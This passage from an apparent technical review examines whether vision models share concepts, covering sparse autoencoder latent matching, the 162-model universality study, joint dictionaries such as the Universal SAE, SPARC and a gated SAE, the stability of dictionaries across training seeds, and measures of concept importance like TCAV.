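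For the large image encoders, this average was 0.463 when latents from any layer could match and 0.265 when the comparison used only the last layer. The gap suggests that models share more in their earlier layers, but it has two other possible causes. Including all layers gives each latent up to 24 times as many candidates, which tends to raise the best match by chance. SAEs trained on the same layer also differ from each other. When Cornet and colleagues trained two on each layer of CLIP's image encoder, the pairs agreed much better in early layers than in late ones, so some of the disagreement between models at the last layer may come from the SAEs.

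The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. At the last layer, CLIP's image latents scored 0.208 against DINOv2's and 0.203 against those of BERT, a text model that was given only the captions. Captions describe what is in the photographs, so we would expect some correlation, but a score of about 0.2 is weak evidence that two models share specifically visual concepts. The scores also depend on the images. The average score for the last layers of image encoders rose to 0.377 on a dataset of flowers and fell to 0.187 on pictures from the web.

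The study is more informative about which concepts only some models share. Cornet and colleagues ranked CLIP's latents by how much better they matched the image encoders of SigLIP2 and DFN, which were also trained with captions, than three encoders trained without captions. To count as shared, a latent also had to reappear in a second SAE trained on CLIP. They then inspected the top 1% (81 latents). Some responded to all sorts of trains, from steam to high-speed. Others responded to pets in odd situations, such as wearing a tie or sitting on a laptop, or to children of a certain age. One responded to horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, which look very different but are all things that people ride.

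This list included groupings such as African animals or Italian food, but no latents for zebras alone or pizzas alone. That would make sense if a model can learn what a zebra looks like from photographs alone, and captions supply some of the broader categories. However, the descriptions come from looking at images, and a latent described as "things to ride" might also be described as "people outdoors in motion".

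### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Matching thousands of units or latents across many models takes a lot of computation, and each model's units are arbitrary axes. Mahner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing how models group images. They used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a vision research collection, with 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. Their 162 models include 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They took the activations from each model's penultimate layer.

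They first computed the similarity of every two images in a model:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where *z*ᵢ is the model's activation vector for image *i* and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. They then looked for a table *W* with one row per image, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that

Sᵢⱼ ≈ Wᵢ₁Wⱼ₁ + Wᵢ₂Wⱼ₂ + … + Wᵢ,₅₀Wⱼ,₅₀

Each column is a dimension, and each number in it is an image's loading on that dimension. If two photographs of food both have high loadings on the same dimension, the product of those loadings adds to their similarity. Because no loading is negative, dimensions can only add similarity, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Columns from different models can be compared directly because they all cover the same 22,248 images.

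To score a dimension's universality, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of its model one-to-one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The similarity *s* of two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Two lists of non-negative numbers always overlap to some degree, so they also shuffled the images in the other model 1,000 times, repeated the pairing each time, and took the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold *a*. The corrected score is

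(s − a) / (1 − a), or 0 if s is below a

A dimension with a similarity of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2 scores 0.375. A dimension's universality is its average score across the 161 other models.

The highest universality score was 0.54. Two runs of the decomposition on the same model typically agreed only to 0.84, so the best dimensions reached nearly two thirds of the realistic maximum. Most dimensions scored far lower. The means below compare the trained models with several baselines.

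| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |

Surprisingly, the untrained networks in the last row agree with one another slightly more than trained networks do, presumably because they process the same images in similar ways. Agreement between models is therefore not in itself a sign of learning. However, the dimensions shared by trained models are largely absent from untrained ones, which suggests that those dimensions are learned.

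### What people saw in the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and had people label one representative dimension from each. Participants saw the 64 images with the highest loadings on a dimension and chose whether the images shared an object or idea ("semantic"), a look such as a colour or texture ("visual"), both, or neither. The final sample was the 432 participants who passed an attention check. A typical participant agreed with the majority label about two thirds of the time, which is well above chance for four options but leaves many individual labels uncertain.

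Nearly all of the most universal dimensions made sense to people, and most were about content, with 80% labelled "semantic" or "both". Most of the least universal ones were labelled "neither". The share labelled "visual" was about the same at all levels of universality. Each cluster counts once in these shares, so a dimension that recurs in a hundred models has the same weight as one found in a single model.

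Two checks that don't involve the raters support the result. One uses the 12 photographs of each kind of object. If a dimension represents "food", its loadings should differ more between pizzas and hammers than among pizzas. About 78% of the variance lay between categories for the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% for the least universal tenth. In the other check, Mahner and colleagues tried to predict the loadings from the names of the objects and, separately, from simple image statistics such as brightness, edges and colour. The better the names predicted a dimension, the more universal it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation was zero for the image statistics.

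This last result qualifies the study's summary, which describes model-specific dimensions as more strongly driven by perceptual properties. Dimensions that people recognised as a colour or texture were no more likely to be specific to one model than to be widely shared. People saw nothing recognisable in most of the model-specific dimensions.

The design may also favour semantic dimensions somewhat. Most THINGS photographs show a single object in the centre, and the raters saw at most one image from each category. For a dimension specific to one narrow kind of object, they would have seen only one good example among 63 other images. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered rooms and from odd angles, the models ranked in much the same order of universality (a correlation of 0.81). This supports the score, but people labelled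 only the dimensions from THINGS.

### Why models might converge

To test whether a particular design produces universal dimensions, Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and compared models that differed in one respect at a time. The average had almost no correlation with the number of weights (0.08) or with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Six models trained on ImageNet scored no higher or lower than six similar ones trained on a much larger version of it. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections were more alike than seven models picked at random.

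They conclude that no single factor in architecture, training objective or data explains universality. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that these factors make no difference. Among 64 models trained on the same classification task, architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variance, with an interval reaching 29%. Several other comparisons involved ten models or fewer.

Universality varied more when training differed more sharply. In a set of ResNet50s trained on the same images for different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variance in universality. Models trained to classify objects scored highest and those trained to remove noise from images scored lowest, but nearly all the models in this set scored well below the rest of the collection. In a separate family, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.106 for one trained on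 ImageNet. A model with narrow enough training can evidently fail to acquire the common dimensions.

If the dimensions are universal because they reflect the visual world, as proposed, brains should have them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this using recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, made while the animals looked at the same photographs. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted the recordings (a correlation of 0.74). The correlation was similar (0.76) for predicting about 4.6 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these judgements and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

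Shared categories, such as animals and tools, do not seem to fully explain these correlations. After a correction for how strongly each model's dimensions follow object categories, the correlation with the monkey data was unchanged and the one with human judgements fell to 0.58. How much untrained networks agreed with one another had no relation to the monkey recordings, but it did predict their success on the human judgements (0.67). Part of the agreement with people may therefore come from image statistics and network design, without any learning.

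Some experimental evidence also comes from nine models that had received extra training to bring their similarity judgements closer to people's. Universality rose in eight of them, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. Making a model more like people can therefore make it more like other models, but this result doesn't establish that the visual world is the common cause. Engineers built nearly all 162 models for tasks that people care about, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may not cover all the visual representations a network could learn.

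### Which level is shared most

Researchers disagree about whether models mainly share simple visual properties or objects and categories. The early evidence from InceptionV1 and related models was limited to detectors for curves and other low-level features. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the representations of a few networks and found mostly visual dimensions. The later 162-model study used a similar decomposition and found that the most widely shared dimensions were semantic.

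Much of this disagreement disappears when comparisons between layers are separated from comparisons within a layer. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis at three earlier depths, on a scale from 0 (the input) to 1 (the penultimate layer), and collected labels for another 2,098 dimensions. In the table, "semantic" is the share of raters who chose "semantic" or "both", and "interpretable" is the share who chose anything except "neither".

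| Depth | Mean universality | Correlation of universality with "semantic" | Correlation of universality with "interpretable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Models agree more in early layers, where raters labelled only 3% of dimensions "semantic" and another 14% "both", so comparing whole layers suggests that simple properties are shared most. Within any one layer, though, the more semantic dimensions recur most, so looking only at the penultimate layer gives the opposite impression. The comparison between layers is less secure, because the score at each depth is relative to other models at that depth, and the untrained networks show that models can agree without having learned anything.

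Matching single units favours neither low-level features nor parts and objects. The 2023 dictionaries contain contours and shading as well as heads and hands. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports matched units throughout the network. One OpenCLIP model has many in its early layers, but this pattern does not hold at other sizes.

The choice of decomposition also affects which shared concepts are found. Fifty dimensions have to account for the similarities among all the images, so they capture broad groupings and miss a texture that matters in only a few photographs. Mahner and colleagues note that their method also can't recover concepts in superposition. An SAE with thousands of latents might find many shared textures in the same layer. According to Mahner and colleagues, Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) belongs to a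 line of work showing that structure shared by models resembles activity in the visual cortex more closely than structure specific to one model does, but that work did not establish what the shared structure contains.

How much models share at any level is also in doubt. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models become more alike as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width and depth can inflate the similarity measures behind such claims. In their view, the similarity that remains is mainly in local structure, meaning which images are each other's near neighbours.

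Larger models offer more candidates for every match, so they could gain matches by chance. In the scaling study, however, the untrained and shuffled baseline networks did not systematically gain matches with size. Mahner and colleagues limit the problem by taking 50 dimensions from every model, whatever its size. With these precautions, larger models have more matched units, but those units make up a smaller share of the network, and average universality barely changes with size. Whether models converge as they grow therefore depends on which of these measures one uses.

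## Training one concept dictionary on several models at once

Matching pairs units or latents that already exist. Another approach is to train one SAE on several models together, so that each latent has the same index in every model. Researchers then don't have to search for pairs, and a latent that fires for one model but not for another points to a difference between them. But the training also pushes the models' codes together, so some of the agreement comes from the method.

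### Three models and one code

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their Universal SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, because a direction in DINOv2's activations has no meaning in SigLIP's. The three models share only the code, a list of 6,144 latents. Each dictionary assigns its own direction to latent 3,000, for example.

The researchers resized DINOv2's grid of patches to match those of the other two models, so that each position covers the same part of the photograph in all three.

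1. The program picks one of the three models at random, say SigLIP.
2. SigLIP's encoder turns a batch of SigLIP activations into codes, keeping only the K strongest latents for each patch.
3. All three decoders use these codes to rebuild their own models' activations for the same patches.
4. The program adds up the three errors and adjusts SigLIP's encoder and dictionary to reduce the total.

With *A*₁ to *A*₃ for the activations, *D*₁ to *D*₃ for the dictionaries and *Z* for the code from the chosen model, the loss is

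‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

This total stays low only if SigLIP's code also carries information that helps reconstruct the activations of DINOv2 and the ViT. Encoding all three models at every step would take much more memory, and training on one random pair at a time converged slowly.

The training used ImageNet photographs and only the final layer of each model. It therefore can't find a concept that one model represents in its final layer and another only in a middle layer.

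### Rebuilding one model from another

If the code is really shared, a code computed from one model should help to rebuild another. The usual score for this is the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

*A* is the true activations, *Â* is the reconstructed activations and *Ā* is the average of the true activations. If the reconstruction has a squared error of 4 and guessing the average has a squared error of 10, R² is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative score.

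On ImageNet, the Universal SAE's reconstruction scores were 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. SAEs trained on one model at a time averaged about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing the code reduces accuracy somewhat. Scores for reconstructing one model's activations from another's code were lower, but positive for every pair. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) retrained the Universal SAE on the same three models as a baseline and found averages of 0.61 within a model and 0.20 between models. By that measurement, one model's code accounts for about a fifth of the variance in another's activations.

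A positive score between two models doesn't show that any particular latent represents the same concept in both, because things that often appear together, such as dogs and grass, also help predict each other.

### The concepts and their names

Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate concepts at every level of abstraction.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Colours | Yellow, blue |
| Textures | Wood, shell, tiling, brown grass |
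| Shapes | Curves, crosses, thin wiry objects |
| Spatial relations | A bird against the sky, contact with the ground |
| Parts | A dog's face without the eyes, bolts, open animal jaws |
| Objects | Keypads |
| Groupings and settings | Faces of animals in a group, auditoriums |

For their main display, Thasarathan and colleagues chose eight latents from the 100 with the highest energy, a measure of how much a latent contributes to reconstruction. They named these latents yellow, blue, wiry objects, birds against the sky, dog faces, bolts, open jaws and groups of animal faces, and didn't ask anyone else to name the images. The eight show the range of the dictionary, but not how many of the other latents are equally clear. The researchers say that a small percentage of concepts made no sense to them, but don't give a figure.

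The latents' responses to images from other datasets also fit their names. The jaw latent responded to human jaws in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A checkerboard latent responded to tiles in a texture collection and to crosswords and sudoku in ImageNet. This is only a partial check, because the researchers again picked the examples.

They also synthesised an image for the same latent in each model separately, a procedure they call coordinated activation maximisation. DINOv2's images showed simple patterns at a much larger scale than the other two models' images did. For "brown grass", some models' images included birds, which suggests that animals also contribute to the latent. However, the procedure relies on MACO, which produced less recognisable pictures for one ViT than for another in Görgün and colleagues' comparison, so a difference between two models' pictures may come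 from the synthesis.

### Counting which models use a latent

A latent fires for a model on a given patch if its activation there exceeds a threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues use two measures based on these firings. The first is firing entropy, which shows how evenly a latent's firings are spread over the models:

FE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the three models' shares of the latent's firings. The entropy is 1 if each model has a third of the firings, 0 if they all come from one model, and ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63, if they are split equally between two models.

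Firing entropy depends only on how many times a latent fires in each model, so a latent that fires on 300 patches in each scores 1 even if the patches are different. It could respond to dogs in one model, cars in another and clouds in the third. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, takes into account whether the patches match. For each model, it is the share of the latent's firings that occur on patches where the latent fires in all three models. The table gives invented examples.

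| Firings in DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT | Patches where all three fire | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportion in each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 240 | 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 300, 300, 300 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 300, 300, 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 600, 200, 100 | 90 | 0.77 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.90 |

In the actual dictionary, the histogram of firing entropies has two peaks, one at the maximum of 1, with more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents, and one near 0.6. Few latents fall below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the second peak as latents shared by exactly two models, which would have an entropy close to 0.6. But a latent with 80% of its firings in one model and 10% in each of the others would score 0.58, so the entropy alone doesn't identify pairs. On the texture collection, a third peak appeared for latents that only one model used, so the number of latents that seem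 specific to one model depends on the photographs.

Co-firing is less common than the entropies might suggest. The study's text says that roughly the first 100 latents, ranked by energy, co-fire 50 to 80% of the time, while the caption of the corresponding figure gives 60 to 80% for the first 200. Frequent co-firing is limited to this small part of the dictionary, and the co-firing rate declines gradually beyond these latents.

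Some co-firing happens by chance. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each of two models, its co-fire proportion would be only 0.01%, so a value above 50% would be strong evidence of agreement. But a latent that fired independently on 80% of patches in each would reach 64% by chance. Ranking by energy tends to favour latents that fire often, so a null baseline with shuffled patches would help show how much of the top latents' co-firing is due to chance.

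The co-fire proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. A co-fire requires all three models to fire, so the figures show that a larger share of DINOv2's firings occur where at least one of the other models doesn't fire. They don't directly show how many concepts any two models share.

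### Concepts that only one model uses

Some of the lowest-entropy latents fire only in DINOv2, and many of these respond to spatial features, such as lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, the corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes. SigLIP has latents that respond to both pictures and writing. Thasarathan and colleagues describe one that responds to star shapes and the word "star", and another that responds to musical instruments and printed notes.

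Both sets make sense given how the models were trained. DINOv2's training on crops and hidden patches may encourage it to represent geometry, and SigLIP's captions link images with words. The study didn't test these explanations by changing the training. SigLIP may also still represent a concept when the latent for it doesn't activate. It might represent perspective, for example, through several other latents or in an earlier layer.

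Zhu and Luo used a different joint method on the same three models and also found geometric structures and spatial patterns among the concepts specific to DINOv2. SigLIP's specific concepts were visual prototypes connected to language, and the ViT's were mainly textures and shape fragments that help distinguish classes. The second finding of spatial concepts in DINOv2 makes it less likely that they are an accident of one dictionary, although researchers again described the concepts by looking at images.

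### What the joint loss builds in

A latent that helps reconstruct the activations of all three models reduces three error terms, while one that helps only with DINOv2's reduces one. Each patch can use only K latents, so training favours the shared ones. Because of this bias, which Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge, the large peak at an entropy of 1 can't be used to estimate how many of a model's concepts the other models share.

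The loss can also join two different concepts, such as fur texture and dog bodies, which Olah and colleagues warned could be mistaken for each other. A single latent with a fur direction in DINOv2's dictionary and a dog direction in SigLIP's would reduce the error for both models, and it would co-fire often on ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

Research on language models, where a joint dictionary for two models is usually called a crosscoder, has raised the same concern. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. It concludes that the training objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. This evidence is only suggestive, because separately trained models can represent the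 same concept along different axes, which would also give a low cosine similarity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also mentions a bias towards shared features and, as one remedy, tests a design that reserves 10% of the dictionary for latents whose directions must be identical in both models. These latents absorb the most prominent common structure, leaving the rest of the dictionary free to represent differences.

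Thasarathan and colleagues checked whether the Universal SAE's latents also appear in SAEs trained on each model separately. They paired the directions one-to-one and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the universal latents, 23% had a match in SigLIP's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the ViT's. Random directions produced no matches, so the overlap is not due to chance. However, the threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

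For the 1,000 latents that co-fired most, the average similarity was 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in the ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP. The most widely shared latents are therefore the most likely to appear without joint training. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched latents may be concepts that only universal training can discover. But two SAEs trained on the same model in the same way also learn some different latents, so a latent may lack a match for reasons unrelated to universal training.

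### Training the same SAE twice

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two dictionaries to maximise the average cosine similarity, and used that average to measure stability. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, it was 0.542. They say this means, as a first approximation, that about half of the concepts remain and the rest are new. But the average could be the same if every direction shifted moderately, so it doesn't show how many concepts disappear.

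In their example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the closest concept in another run, and they describe it as having no counterpart. The same value would have counted as a match in the Universal SAE study. A proper control for the 23%, 26% and 38% figures would be to train two ordinary SAEs on each model, with the same number of latents, and apply the same threshold.

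Language models show similar instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs that penalise the size of the latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

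Yet a second SAE may still capture what a latent represents, even if that latent doesn't reappear in it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction. The unstable ones differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space.

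One SAE might represent such a region with three perpendicular directions, while another uses a single direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three, so none of the three pairs would pass a strict threshold, even though both SAEs represent the same region. If vision models behave like GPT-2, comparing individual latents underestimates how much two dictionaries have in common.

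Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE to make dictionaries more stable. It first groups the activations into clusters, then requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with at most a small deviation. On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927 with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this improvement comes from the starting point. Every archetypal run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs are identical before training. They tested this with the public example code for archetypal SAEs, which uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The table converts their distances into average similarities.

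| SAE | Similarity of two runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starting points | 0.57 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, same cluster centres | 0.76 | 0.542 |
| TopK, same cluster centres | 0.93 | 0.570 |

An ordinary SAE with a fixed starting point was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on a language model from different random starting points. The runs grew more alike during training, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs. The vision test used one class of images and one set of training settings, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. But the high stability score isn't evidence that the data lead independent runs to the same concepts. The same caution applies to any joint dictionary retrained from a fixed starting point.

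### Forcing every model to use the same latents

In the Universal SAE, each encoder selects its own K latents, so two models may use different ones for the same patch. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes all the models use the same K latents. It adds up each latent's scores across the models and keeps the K latents with the highest totals. The models can still differ in how strongly they activate a latent. At each training step, SPARC also uses every model's code to reconstruct every other model's activations, whereas the Universal SAE picks one encoder at random.

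Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained it on DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, with one vector for each image or text. To see whether a latent meant the same thing in two encoders, they listed the human-assigned labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each, and computed the overlap:

J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

Here *a* and *b* are the counts of a given label in the two lists. If one list has 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other has 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67. They also counted the latents that fired at least once in every encoder.

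| Method | Latents active in all three encoders | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| SPARC without rebuilding across models | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| SPARC with separate selection | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| SPARC with neither | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 45.3% | 0.22 |

The version with neither component amounts to three unconnected SAEs, so it serves as a null baseline. It had slightly more latents active in all three encoders than SPARC did, which makes this count a poor measure of shared concepts. Overlap is a better measure, and SPARC's 0.80 is far above the baseline of 0.17, while the Universal SAE's 0.22 is barely above it.

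This comparison may be unfair to the Universal SAE. The retrained version's R² for DINOv2 was only 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original study, which used patches and no text. The retrained version evidently didn't learn to represent DINOv2 well, so its low overlap doesn't mean the original dictionary was equally poor.

SPARC's own score is partly a result of its design, since joint selection alone raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73. Each latent picked for an image is picked for all the encoders, so their lists of top images come from the same pool. DINOv2's code also depends on the text given to CLIP. Compared with separate selection, joint selection lowered the R² for rebuilding an encoder's own activations from 0.732 to 0.663 for CLIP's images and from 0.874 to 0.725 for its text, but raised it from 0.069 to 0.690 for DINOv2.

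A stricter test lets each model select its latents alone. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four language models, comparing SPARC with their own method, also called SharedSAE. Under joint selection, latent activations were more strongly correlated across models with SPARC than with SharedSAE. When each model selected alone, the correlations were stronger with SharedSAE, and the variance that SPARC explained fell from 73% to 61%, mostly because of one model. SharedSAE, which is trained with a single random model making the selection in half of the steps, explained about 80% of the variance in both cases. Nobody has yet reported this test for SPARC on vision models, so the figure of 0.80 is better evidence that SPARC can align vision models than that they were already aligned.

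### A dictionary with shared and private parts

The Universal SAE and SPARC share the numbering of the latents, but each model still has its own directions. Zhu and Luo's gated SAE goes further and gives all the models one common dictionary, plus a private dictionary for each. A fixed random projection first gives every model's activations the same length, and a single encoder turns them into a code *z* with 6,144 latents, at most 32 of them active. Each latent has a gate *g* between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it goes to the shared dictionary *D* and how much to model *i*'s private dictionary *D*ᵢ:

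â = (g × z)D + ((1 − g) × z)Dᵢ

The loss penalises errors in both the full reconstruction and the reconstruction from the shared part alone. It also encourages similar activation strengths across models for the same shared latents, and pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. This design allows for model-specific concepts from the start, whereas a dictionary that favours sharing leaves them to appear as exceptions.

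For DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT, the full reconstruction had an average R² of 0.60. The shared dictionary alone reached 0.54 and the private ones alone 0.11. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with averages of 0.20 for the Universal SAE and 0.41 for SPARC when one model's code is used to reconstruct another model's activations. These tests aren't equivalent, because the gated SAE reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own code, which is easier. A shared dictionary could in principle also score well by using different latents for different models.

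In a more direct test, Zhu and Luo took an image's shared reconstruction from one model and retrieved the most similar reconstructions from another. In a version with four models and about 5,000 images, the same image came first in 3% of cases and among the first 50 in 21%, compared with roughly 0.02% and 1% by chance. The shared part contains information that transfers between models, but the codes that two models produce for the same photograph are far from interchangeable.

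The fourth model in that version was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so the common dictionary isn't limited to transformers. In a version with only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and the ViT, the shared part rebuilt ConvNeXt with an R² of 0.63. Adding SigLIP to these three lowered the shared part's average R² from about 0.58 to 0.54 and raised the private part's from about 0.11 to 0.15, as one would expect if some concepts are common to three models but not to all four.

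Zhu and Luo also applied the finished dictionary to CLIP, which they had not used to train it. They trained only a new private dictionary and a linear map from CLIP's activations into the finished dictionary's space. The shared part reached an R² of about 0.5. Some of this success may come from the map, since it was trained to fit the dictionary. Repeating the test with a dictionary of random directions would show how much.

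The boundary between shared and private concepts depends on the training settings. More weight on shared reconstruction weakened retrieval between models, and more weight on agreement made reconstruction worse. When the pressure on the gates was too strong, they closed quickly and alignment suffered. Zhu and Luo say there is currently no principled way to choose how strong that pressure should be, so whoever trains the dictionary partly decides how much of a model's representation counts as common.

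## Measuring whether a concept matters to the model

Whether a shared concept is also important depends on whether we measure how much it contributes to reconstructing the activations or how much it affects the model's output. For example, a latent for blurred backgrounds might help reconstruct most patches without affecting the predicted class, while a latent for lettering might fire rarely but determine the class when it does.

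### A share of the reconstruction

Thasarathan and colleagues rank the latents of their Universal SAE by energy:

Energy(k) = ‖mean(zₖ) × dₖ‖²

Here mean(zₖ) is the latent's average activation over all patches, including those where it is zero, and dₖ is its direction in the dictionary.

Suppose two latents each have a direction of length 1 and an activation of 5 whenever they fire. One fires on 10% of patches, so its mean activation is 0.5 and its energy is 0.25. The other fires on 1%, so its mean activation is 0.05 and its energy is 0.0025. The first latent's energy is 100 times the second's, although both are equally strong when they fire.

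Much of this gap arises because the formula averages first and squares afterwards. Squaring the contribution to each patch and then averaging would give 2.5 and 0.25, a tenfold difference. This second calculation is closer to how much the squared error would grow if the latent were deleted, so energy favours frequent latents more than their part in the reconstruction warrants. In the extreme case, a latent with the same activation on every patch would have a very high energy but couldn't help distinguish one image from another. Such latents may well exist in the Universal SAE, because its published formula adds no offset back after decoding, so the latents must also supply the average activation.

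Even an exact measure of a latent's share in the reconstruction wouldn't show whether the model uses the latent for anything.

### Nudging the activations

Ghorbani and colleagues measured importance by the effect on a classifier's output. They used the TCAV score, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). Write *f*(*x*) for the activations of image *x* in one layer, *h* for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, and *v* for a direction that leads towards the activations of the concept's examples. Then

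TCAV = share of the class's images for which ∇h(f(x)) · v > 0

If a small nudge towards "lettering" raises the police-van score for 45 out of 50 photographs of police vans, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of each change counts, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly on every image has a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it a great deal on half of the images has a TCAV score of 0.5. The TCAV score also describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the concept disappeared.

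Ghorbani and colleagues took their concepts directly from photographs. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they cut 50 images into pieces at three levels of detail, ran each piece through the classifier Inception-V3, grouped the pieces with similar activations and discarded the outliers. They treated each group as a candidate concept and ranked the groups by TCAV score. For "carousel", the lights ranked above the seats. Jerseys ranked high for "basketball", probably because they are common in the training images; 48 of the 50 that the researchers inspected had a jersey in them.

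### Adding and removing pieces of the image

To check the ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues cut up another 1,000 photographs and assigned each piece to the concept it most resembled. When they showed the classifier only the pieces belonging to the top five concepts, it recovered about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed those pieces from the photographs, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

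Removing a concept leaves a hole in the photograph. Photographs with holes are unlike the classifier's training images, so the holes themselves may cause some of the errors. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. These comparisons control for the number of concepts but not for their area, and an important concept may cover more of the picture.

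They also tested whether the classifier could identify a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by pasting examples of its four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. The classifier named the right class for more than 80% of these images in 20 classes, and for more than 40% in over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Jerseys, zebra skin and king snake patterns were among the concepts the classifier could use in this way. For these classes, it needs the parts but not the whole object, so a concept can be important to its output even if it hasn't recognised an object the way a person would.

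### A region of the image is not a latent

An image region usually contains more than one concept, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares removing regions with removing latents, using a convolutional network trained to recognise aircraft types and an SAE trained on the network's last stage. Blurring the regions where selected latents were active lowered the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur extended to neighbouring patches. Suppressing the latents directly in the activations had a much smaller effect and changed none of the final predictions.

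The likely reason is that the class evidence is spread over many latents and positions. Blurring an engine suppresses every latent that responds to it, whereas suppressing one latent leaves the others in place. Blurring therefore shows that the network uses something in the region, but the latent may be only a small part of what it uses.

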